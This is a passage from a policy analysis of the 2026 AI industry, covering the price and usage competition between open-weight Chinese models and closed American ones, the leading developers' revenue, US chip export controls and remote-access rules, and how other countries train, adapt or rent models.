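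A stable ratio would be compatible with the worked example, because the analysis compares two whole groups of models, not pairs of equal quality. The leaders keep replacing old models with better ones, so their newest model may always have a premium even if each model loses its premium within months.

Similar models also differ widely in price. 华尔街见闻's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, quotes an OpenRouter analyst who found Chinese open-weight models 60 to 90 percent cheaper than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.8 on one widely followed test of agents, at about a fifth of the cost. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work.

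The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid fell from $0.88 per million tokens in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November, a drop of 84 percent. This was mostly not a price war. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) gives the platform's own breakdown of the fall:

- 33 percent came from caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed.
- 28 percent came from customers moving to cheaper open-weight models.
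- 16 percent came from a higher share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens.
- About 3 percent came from new models that launched at lower prices.

Competition from followers directly explains the second of these and may have contributed to others. But a customer who kept using the same closed model in the same way would have saved far less than 84 percent. According to the CNBC report, leading American developers were raising the prices of their best models.

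### Who uses what

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens over the year to November. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31 percent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 percent in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. These shares imply that customers paid roughly eight to ten times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones.

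Token counts exaggerate how much useful work the cheap models do. Agents accounted for 79 percent of tokens in November but only 21 percent of requests, because they resend the same instructions and files at every step. Most of those tokens are cached input, which costs about an eighth as much as fresh input. In early November, accounts that behaved like agents paid $0.12 per million tokens, compared with $0.41 for accounts that behaved like people.

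Chinese models had more traffic on OpenRouter than any other country's for 30 weeks in a row. In the week ending 22 November, six of them processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, and one small DeepSeek model accounted for 65 trillion of those. OpenRouter's customers spend the most on software implementation. 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of that spending. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent, which suggests that an open-weight developer can compete for valuable work as well as for low-priced, high-volume use.

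OpenRouter's customers are not typical. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the figures leave out usage through developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own computers. The first three omissions probably make followers look stronger than they are, since a company that has settled on Claude or ChatGPT has little reason to go through an intermediary. Leaving out models that companies run themselves makes followers look weaker, because those companies mostly use open weights.

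Other data support the general picture. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a similar gateway to many models. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56 percent of the gateway's tokens in August, while the average price per token fell by 23.2 percent. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August. Cloutier and colleagues note that this was twice what OpenAI was selling developers at the end of March. OpenAI's figure is five months older, and usage was growing rapidly, so the comparison does not show that Fireworks had overtaken OpenAI.

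### American companies and Chinese models

Much of this demand comes from the United States. 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* reports that Chinese models accounted for about 58 percent of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter in July 2026, up from less than 10 percent in early 2025. Lindy, a start-up that builds AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June and expected to save millions of dollars within months.

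On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook* after a seven-month investigation. They examined three companies, which they called "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, based its Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) also reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to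 any Chinese developer. Sales figures therefore exclude Airbnb's and DoorDash's use of these models, and the developers earn nothing from it to fund their next model.

The chairmen concluded that Chinese models are spreading because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance. They fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment American carriers bought despite official warnings. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace that equipment.

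DoorDash's evidence only partly supports that comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model, which is embedded in a larger system, would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A company can also keep using weights it has downloaded even if the developer later raises its prices or changes its licence. It would still depend on the developer for new versions, and the chairmen note that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Their stronger point is that models are hard to trace once other companies modify and rename them.

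The chairmen also attribute the low prices partly to state funds and subsidised computing, which help Chinese developers bear heavy losses. Subsidies may explain how the developers can afford to train models and give them away, a strategy that also serves Beijing's aims abroad. But American hosts pay for their own chips and electricity, so the subsidies do not explain why those models are cheap to run in America.

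Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations. The chairmen want the government to:

- support an American open-weight initiative
- keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- create an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product
- test Chinese models systematically

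They also call for sharing information about threats and penalising developers who extract capabilities from American models without permission. Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, less than two weeks later. Ergo may eventually fill part of the gap, although it still trails Moonshot's best model.

### The leaders' revenue

Anthropic's revenue has grown rapidly, which suggests that followers have not yet turned models into a commodity, since that should have hurt the leaders' revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports a run rate (recent revenue extended over a full year) of $4 billion in July 2025 and over $9 billion by January 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third.

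OpenAI is also very large but loses a lot of money. The third-quarter figures below come from Mowshowitz, from Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), and from 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 45% | 50% |
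| Adjusted operating result per dollar of revenue | profit of 11 to 15 cents | loss of $1.09 |
| Commitments to buy computing | about $800 billion | about $750 billion by the end of 2029 |

The two companies account differently for sales through cloud platforms, which explains part of the difference in revenue. Anthropic's profit also looks better than it would under standard accounting. The research firm Sacra reports an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of the year. Anthropic's net loss for the same period was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was a non-cash charge from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments.

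Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. It raised $81 billion, the most of any company in history, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, or roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That valuation makes sense only if investors expect growth to continue and margins to hold up. The shares fell below $83 within a week, according to Thomas Terrats in *Fortune*, but by 4 December they were trading 45 percent above the offering price.

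OpenAI's revenue reportedly stopped growing in the autumn. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its plan. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash this year, though it had about $130 billion available. These figures come from anonymous sources, and companies can calculate a run rate in several ways.

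Cheap models may have contributed to OpenAI's trouble, but the *Journal*'s sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Forlini also points to Anthropic's strength with businesses and to a popular new Google model. A few months earlier, the positions had been reversed. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter to unpopular versions of Claude Opus, customer concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data, and a strong model from OpenAI. Customers seem quick to switch when another leader has a better model, but they are still willing to pay for quality.

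### Will models become a commodity?

Smaller developers could take business from the leading ones because most of what companies use AI models for, such as summarising documents, extracting data and answering customers, does not need the best model. One investor told Axios that open-source models might eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries, leaving 5 percent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

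That would not necessarily ruin the leaders. If a query to a leading model costs 50 times as much, as in Krikorian's extreme case, the leaders would earn about 72 percent of the revenue from 5 percent of the queries. At eight times the price, they would earn about 30 percent. The investor's forecast could therefore mean anything from a comfortable business to a severe loss of market share for the leaders, depending on how much better their models are at the hardest 5 percent of queries.

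They may be much better on long, complete projects. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic published results in November 2026 when it announced Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent. Under the pricing formula, that 20-point difference is worth a premium of about $100 per attempt on a $500 project.

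This is the clearest sign that the best model can still be well ahead on work people pay for. It is limited evidence about followers because Anthropic reported the results itself and the two runners-up are also closed models from leading developers. The best score in October 2025 was 2.5 percent, so today's second-best models would have been far ahead of everyone then. If followers reach 41 percent within several months, leaders will need to sell work on harder projects.

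Leaders also have advantages outside the model, such as the software that Anthropic has built around Claude. Large customers provide revenue as well as feedback. Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, and together they provided 74 percent of its revenue.

These advantages keep some customers better than others. A company whose engineers have built their routines around Claude Code would have trouble leaving, while one that only sends text to a model and gets text back can switch as quickly as Lindy did. The leaders' models are also not always more reliable, since a government cannot shut down a model on a customer's own servers as easily as it took Fable 5 offline.

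The evidence so far suggests a split market, in which routine work is becoming a commodity while the hardest work still earns a high premium. One warning sign for the leaders is that spending on OpenRouter has grown more slowly than usage since early October, perhaps because customers have begun to watch their costs.

### Concentration in chips, cloud services and distribution

Open-weight models need chips and data centres just as closed ones do. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. If competition lowers the price of models but not the price of chips, more of the industry's profit will go to the companies that supply the chips.

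Nvidia gives away its own Nemotron models because it expects customisable AI to increase demand for its chips. But its customers still have to earn enough to pay for those chips. On 4 December, after the report on OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12 percent. OpenAI's trouble was only part of the reason, because a Senate hearing about Nvidia the day before also hurt AI stocks.

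A large market share does not always mean market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, draws on earlier economic research to argue that whether it does depends on how the market is defined, and that efficient companies can win a large share fairly. One of DeepSeek's models handled almost a third of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of November, but DeepSeek could hardly raise the price much because other companies can run its published weights. A cloud provider with a similar share has more power if its customers have built their systems around its services.

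In a later article, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Korinek and Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading developers. They worry that one company could still come to dominate the market, or that companies controlling chips, cloud services or popular applications could extend their market power to AI models.

Competition authorities have focused on the second danger. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the deals required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services, and warned that such terms could make switching harder and limit other developers' access to computing. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well, and proposed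 investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special rules. The European Commission turned to distribution in December 2025, when it opened an investigation into Meta's restrictions on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp.

None of these measures limits the price of models, and there is little need for a limit while followers stay close to the leaders. The House chairmen's proposals could weaken that competition. Keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure may be justified on security grounds, but until American open-weight models are as good as the Chinese ones, the affected buyers would have fewer cheap alternatives and the leaders could charge them more.

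## Do chip export controls still work?

American export controls limit how much AI China can run more than how good its models are. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, but they have far fewer advanced chips than American companies. The policy is hard to judge because Washington has never applied it consistently. Nvidia legally sold China about a million weakened chips in 2024, and in 2026 the government began licensing much stronger ones.

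### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling China their best AI chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the policy a landmark in US-China relations. The controls also cover chip-design software and the machines that make chips. They apply to foreign manufacturers that use American technology, so TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, cannot make advanced AI chips for Chinese companies.

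The 2022 rule applied to chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but had slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that officials relied too much on connection speed and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. The government stopped sales of the H800 in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory, so it is better for running models than for training them.

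Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 rules as a bet that time and innovation were on America's side. Policy has gone back and forth since then. In December 2024 the US government added 140 companies to the list of those that cannot receive American technology without a licence, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. A month later it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, then agreed in July to license them. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that China could buy the far stronger H200 in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra.

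### What Nvidia may sell to China now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The current limits come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January. Officials decide case by case on sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They presume that they will refuse a licence for anything stronger. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the speeds of leading chips. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 in their list, which gives these values:

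| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 12,032 | 3,200 | Chinese product |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | presumed refusal |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 40,000 | 8,000 | presumed refusal |

The seller has to meet several conditions:

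- China may receive no more than half as many of a given chip as American customers have received.
- The sales must not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

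Because of the testing rule, chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States, where the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The government presumably hopes that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep using its software and put less effort into Huawei's.

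### Beijing's limits on the H200

Since January, American approval has not been the main obstacle to H200 sales to China. BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list the chips as approved but not shipped. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster.

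But the Chinese government wants companies to depend less on American technology, and it approved the first H200 imports only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

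Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. That figure is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had sold them all that quarter, they would have cost an average of $4,000 each, while an H100 originally sold for about $44,000. Either Nvidia sold most of those chips in other quarters, or the estimate is too high.

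Even the smaller deliveries matter, because 10,000 H200s running at 40 percent of their top speed can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, nearly eight times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train R1.

### Smuggling, renting and the Senate hearing

Chinese companies can also get restricted computing power illegally or by renting it abroad. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes early examples of both. The Chinese AI company iFlyTek rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, and others bought chips through intermediaries. Blablová and Rahman think smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of powerful chips in 2024, a small number compared with the million that Nvidia sold legally. The legal chips were weaker, but they probably still supplied most of the foreign computing power that reached China that year.

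Smuggling became a political crisis for Nvidia in the autumn of 2026. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had never conceded this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

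Much of the questioning at the Senate hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had bought Nvidia chips, and Jensen Huang's relationship with one of its former executives. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is also investigating.

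The senators also asked why the government had allowed so much. In the opening statements in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access as ways around the controls. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, blamed the administration as well as Huang. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

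### From fewer chips to less power

The controls rest on a chain of reasoning:

fewer chips → less computing power → weaker models → less economic and military power

Smuggling, renting and Chinese chipmaking make chip controls less effective at limiting computing power. A narrow capability gap is evidence that limiting computing power also doesn't make models much weaker. Followers can copy methods, distill other models and build on open weights, so a large disadvantage in compute has left them only months behind.

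A lag of months reduces a country's power more in some uses of AI than in others. If an older model does the job well enough, a bank summarising documents or an army sorting satellite images loses almost nothing by using it. An older model is a bigger handicap in a contest, such as trying to find a flaw in software before the other side repairs it.

Computing power also matters directly, because a country needs chips to run its models, however good they are. Suppose one country has five million chips and another has one million, and each chip can run ten AI agents. The first country's model completes 95 percent of its tasks and the second's completes 90 percent.

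useful work = chips × agents per chip × success rate

In the same amount of time, the first country's agents complete 47.5 million tasks and the second country's complete 9 million, a ratio of 5.3 to one. If the second country's models were equally good, the ratio would fall only to five to one. This is the best argument for keeping the controls when the capability gap is small.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, the fifth million agents will probably do less valuable work than the first million. Second, Chinese chips are most useful for running models. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. If Huawei can make enough chips, the limit on the number of AI systems could loosen before the limit on training does.

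### How much computing power each country has

The five-to-one ratio in the example is close to an actual estimate. In April 2025, Epoch AI researchers and collaborators published a dataset of 500 large AI clusters in which the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance and China had 15 percent. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's clusters, and Chinese companies have good reasons not to disclose theirs. It also assigned clusters to countries by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia do not count as Chinese.

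Measured by training compute, the gap is slightly larger. Epoch AI estimated in January 2025 that the largest Chinese language models would need about two years to reach the training compute that the largest models elsewhere had already used, assuming growth of 2.9-fold a year. That implies a gap of about 8.4-fold. Its alternative fit, 3.5-fold annual growth for one and a half years, implies a gap of 6.5-fold. These estimates are nearly two years old, and American companies have built a great deal since.

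China's own production was small in 2024, when Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips. Huawei aimed to make 400,000 of the 910 series in 2025. Even if all 400,000 had been the faster 910C, the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would have about twice their combined speed. Blablová and Rahman add that a very large training run is difficult because dozens of Chinese developers share the supply and the chips often have defects.

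### Have the controls failed?

Critics of the controls can point to models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights. If the aim was to keep China away from the frontier, four years of restrictions have not achieved it. The chip shortage also gave Chinese developers a strong reason to save compute, and DeepSeek's methods for doing so have since spread widely.

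The controls may also have helped create a competitor to Nvidia. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a seven-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which was well beyond what the controls were supposed to let Chinese chipmakers produce. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 and three times as fast by mid-2025. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 90 percent before the controls to about 50 percent in May 2025, according to Huang. Beijing's limits on the H200 suggest that it now values independence more than a quick supply of better chips.

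Defenders reply that these successes still depended on foreign technology. Over 90 percent of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in Epoch AI's data were trained on Western hardware. Even Huawei's chips relied partly on Taiwan's TSMC, which made an estimated two million or more of the main components for the 910B and shipped them to Huawei's shell companies after the controls began. That is about ten times the number of 910Bs that Huawei made in 2024. Fewer than half the chips that SMIC produces at this level reportedly work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

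Chinese developers also say they are short of chips, as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng did in 2024, before the company became famous. Their orders are stronger evidence than their complaints, because they want the rules changed. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered large numbers of H20 chips even though Nvidia had weakened them.

Without the controls, Chinese developers might lag the leaders by less, or not at all. If the leaders' effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as assumed here, doubling a follower's compute would shorten its lag by about three months. So if the controls have halved the compute Chinese developers could otherwise have bought, they account for about three months of the lag, which is a large part of most recent estimates. Nobody knows how much the controls have actually reduced Chinese developers' compute, because smaller budgets also limit what these companies can buy.

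The evidence suggests that export controls have made Chinese AI development slower and more expensive, but China still has good models. The controls might have done more if the US government had not kept approving weakened chips for export, so the results so far are a poor guide to what strict controls would achieve.

### Delay or a lasting limit

Strict controls could keep China's compute growing more slowly than America's for many years. The effect would depend on whether the capability in question has a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues warn that bounded and unbounded measures of the same capability may support opposite policies.

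Epoch AI's growth rates give a sense of the scale. Suppose training compute grows 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere, and everyone also gains 2.8-fold a year from better algorithms. In one year, China then covers this fraction of the progress made elsewhere:

ln(2.9 × 2.8) / ln(4.8 × 2.8) = 2.09 / 2.60 = 0.81

The lag grows each year by the remaining 0.19 years, or about 2.3 months. A seven-month lag would become about 30 months after ten years.

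On a bounded task, such as writing correct answers to routine legal questions, the longer lag would eventually make no difference, because both countries' models would be close to perfect. The controls would only have delayed China. On an unbounded measure, such as the length of task a model can finish, the same controls could sustain a growing advantage. If that length keeps doubling every seven months, the leading country's models could finish tasks twice as long with a seven-month lead and about 20 times as long with a 30-month lead.

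This argument holds only if the difference in growth lasts. If Chinese factories become able to make good chips in large numbers, compute could grow equally fast in both countries and the lag would stop increasing. If China also caught up in total compute, the advantage would disappear on both kinds of measure. The controls on chipmaking machines may therefore matter more in the long run than the controls on chips. Blablová and Rahman expected in 2025 that China would be at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, unless the controls weakened or China solved several hard problems unusually fast.

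Export controls can be worthwhile even if they only delay a rival. If a capability would add $60 billion a year to the rival's economy, a six-month delay causes a one-time loss of about $30 billion. Meanwhile, the country imposing the delay loses chip sales, worth $2.4 billion a quarter at the recent rate for Nvidia's licensed chips. It also gives its rival a reason to replace those chips permanently. Delaying a military capability is worth much more if a crisis occurs during the delay and very little if none does, so its value depends mostly on luck.

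### Limits on renting computing power

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes renting chips through the cloud as one of the easiest ways around the controls. The American government has already responded with a rule on remote access, which was announced on 15 November and took effect four days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule.

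According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit applies worldwide and covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

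Dividing 12 million by the H200's TPP of 15,824 gives about 758 chips. A cluster of that size could train DeepSeek's V3 in roughly five months. At 40 percent of top speed, it would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power for small projects but not for frontier training. It also counts connected data centres as one, which makes it harder to get around the limit by splitting a large project between them.

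Controls on renting chips remotely may need a stronger legal basis. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has regulated the chips inside a data centre because its authority over the rental service is less clear. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS that authority, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains.

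Honest companies bear much of the burden of export controls. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects that cloud providers will need to check customers more closely and record individual transactions. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Local data-centre companies in those countries will find it harder to compete, and some of their Chinese customers will turn to Huawei.

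### Location checks and the defence bill

A chip could also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the time that takes. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time puts a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds / 2

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays can also cause it. Checking location this way would make smuggling harder to hide, but it would not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip that is where it is supposed to be.

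Location checks need secure keys on every chip, a network of trusted servers, and inspectors who follow up on suspicious results. The checks cannot easily cover chips that smugglers have already moved and disconnected from the internet. Foreign buyers may also worry that a feature that reports a chip's location could later let the US government switch the chip off, and that worry would make Chinese chips more attractive.

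Congress may soon require location checks on advanced chips. The House's annual defence bill now includes the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, and Bloomberg expects Congress to pass the bill within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). As first proposed, the Chip Security Act would require the location checks, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to rival countries, and the Match Act would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking machines. Beijing has denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Match Act could also cause trouble with the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML, which makes nearly all the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips,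 would lose sales in China.

### Penalties for distillation and limits on the best models

Chip controls cannot stop a company from learning from an American model over the internet. The leading developers forbid this in their terms of service, but a contract is hard to enforce against a company in China. The House chairmen who investigated Chinese models want the government to penalise companies that do it, possibly by adding them to the list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology.

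If distillation reduces a follower's compute needs threefold, stopping it completely would add at most about five months to the lag. Proving distillation is also a problem, because the American developer holds most of the evidence and competes with the company it accuses. A broadly written law against distillation could catch American start-ups and university researchers, who often train models on other models' outputs, sometimes with permission.

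The government could go further and bar Chinese users, or everyone outside a trusted group, from using the best models. This would protect new capabilities more directly than a penalty after the fact. But it would require identity checks on millions of customers and cost the developers sales. Customers in friendly countries might switch to Chinese open-weight models if they could not rely on getting the American ones.

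The AI Diffusion Rule would have put export controls on the weights of some advanced models. BIS formally removed that control category in November, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips.

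## What do other countries gain or lose?

Countries without a leading AI developer gain a lot from a short lag, because they can download free models that are only months behind the best. But they still need chips and electricity to run them. The supply also depends mostly on a few Chinese companies, which could stop publishing their models.

### Train, adapt or rent

A government that wants AI for its hospitals, schools or tax office can train its own model, adapt an open-weight one or pay to use a closed one.

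Europe has an example of the first. On 3 December 2026 a European consortium called OpenEuroLLM released a model it had trained from scratch. *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model has 9 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages, using 1,024 chips on an Italian supercomputer. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a sixth of what DeepSeek used for V3. At DeepSeek's cost per FLOP, the chip time would cost roughly $1 million. The consortium also published its training data, so a government can check what the model learned from.

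Prelude 9B is a base model and still needs post-training. Its design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen3, so it is not fully independent. Getting near the frontier costs far more. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at about $200 million.

Singapore's national AI programme decided to build its flagship language model by adapting Qwen3, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford analysis of Chinese open-weight developers. This spares Singapore the cost of pre-training and lets it concentrate on its own needs. Language is a common reason for such projects. *Portugal Launches 'Amália,' an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese* (Jungco, 2026) describes another example, from July 2026.

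A country that rents AI models can use the best ones for as long as the supplier's government allows it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers that day. The order made no exception for allies, and the government's letter did not give details of the security concern. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, calls the order a reversal of policy. Fable 5 seems to have returned on 1 July, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

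| | Train | Adapt | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at the start | $1 million for a small model, $200 million near the frontier | Some further training, plus chips to run the model | Almost nothing, then a fee for every token |
| Control | Complete, including the training data | Can modify the model and keep data private | The supplier sets the terms |
| Capability | Far behind on a small budget | About three months behind at best | The best on sale |
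| Dependence | Chip suppliers | Chip suppliers, and whoever publishes the next model | The developer and its government |

### How far Chinese models have spread

Countries that adapt a model now often start from a Chinese one. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, describes the attraction as about 90 percent of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

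Most of the figures come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers for 15.8 percent, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. That month, 63 percent of new derivative models, which are modified versions that people upload for others to use, were based on Chinese models.

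Qwen alone had over 100,000 derivative models by the end of 2025, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Kotasthane and colleagues put the number at over 200,000 by the summer of 2026, along with more than a billion downloads.

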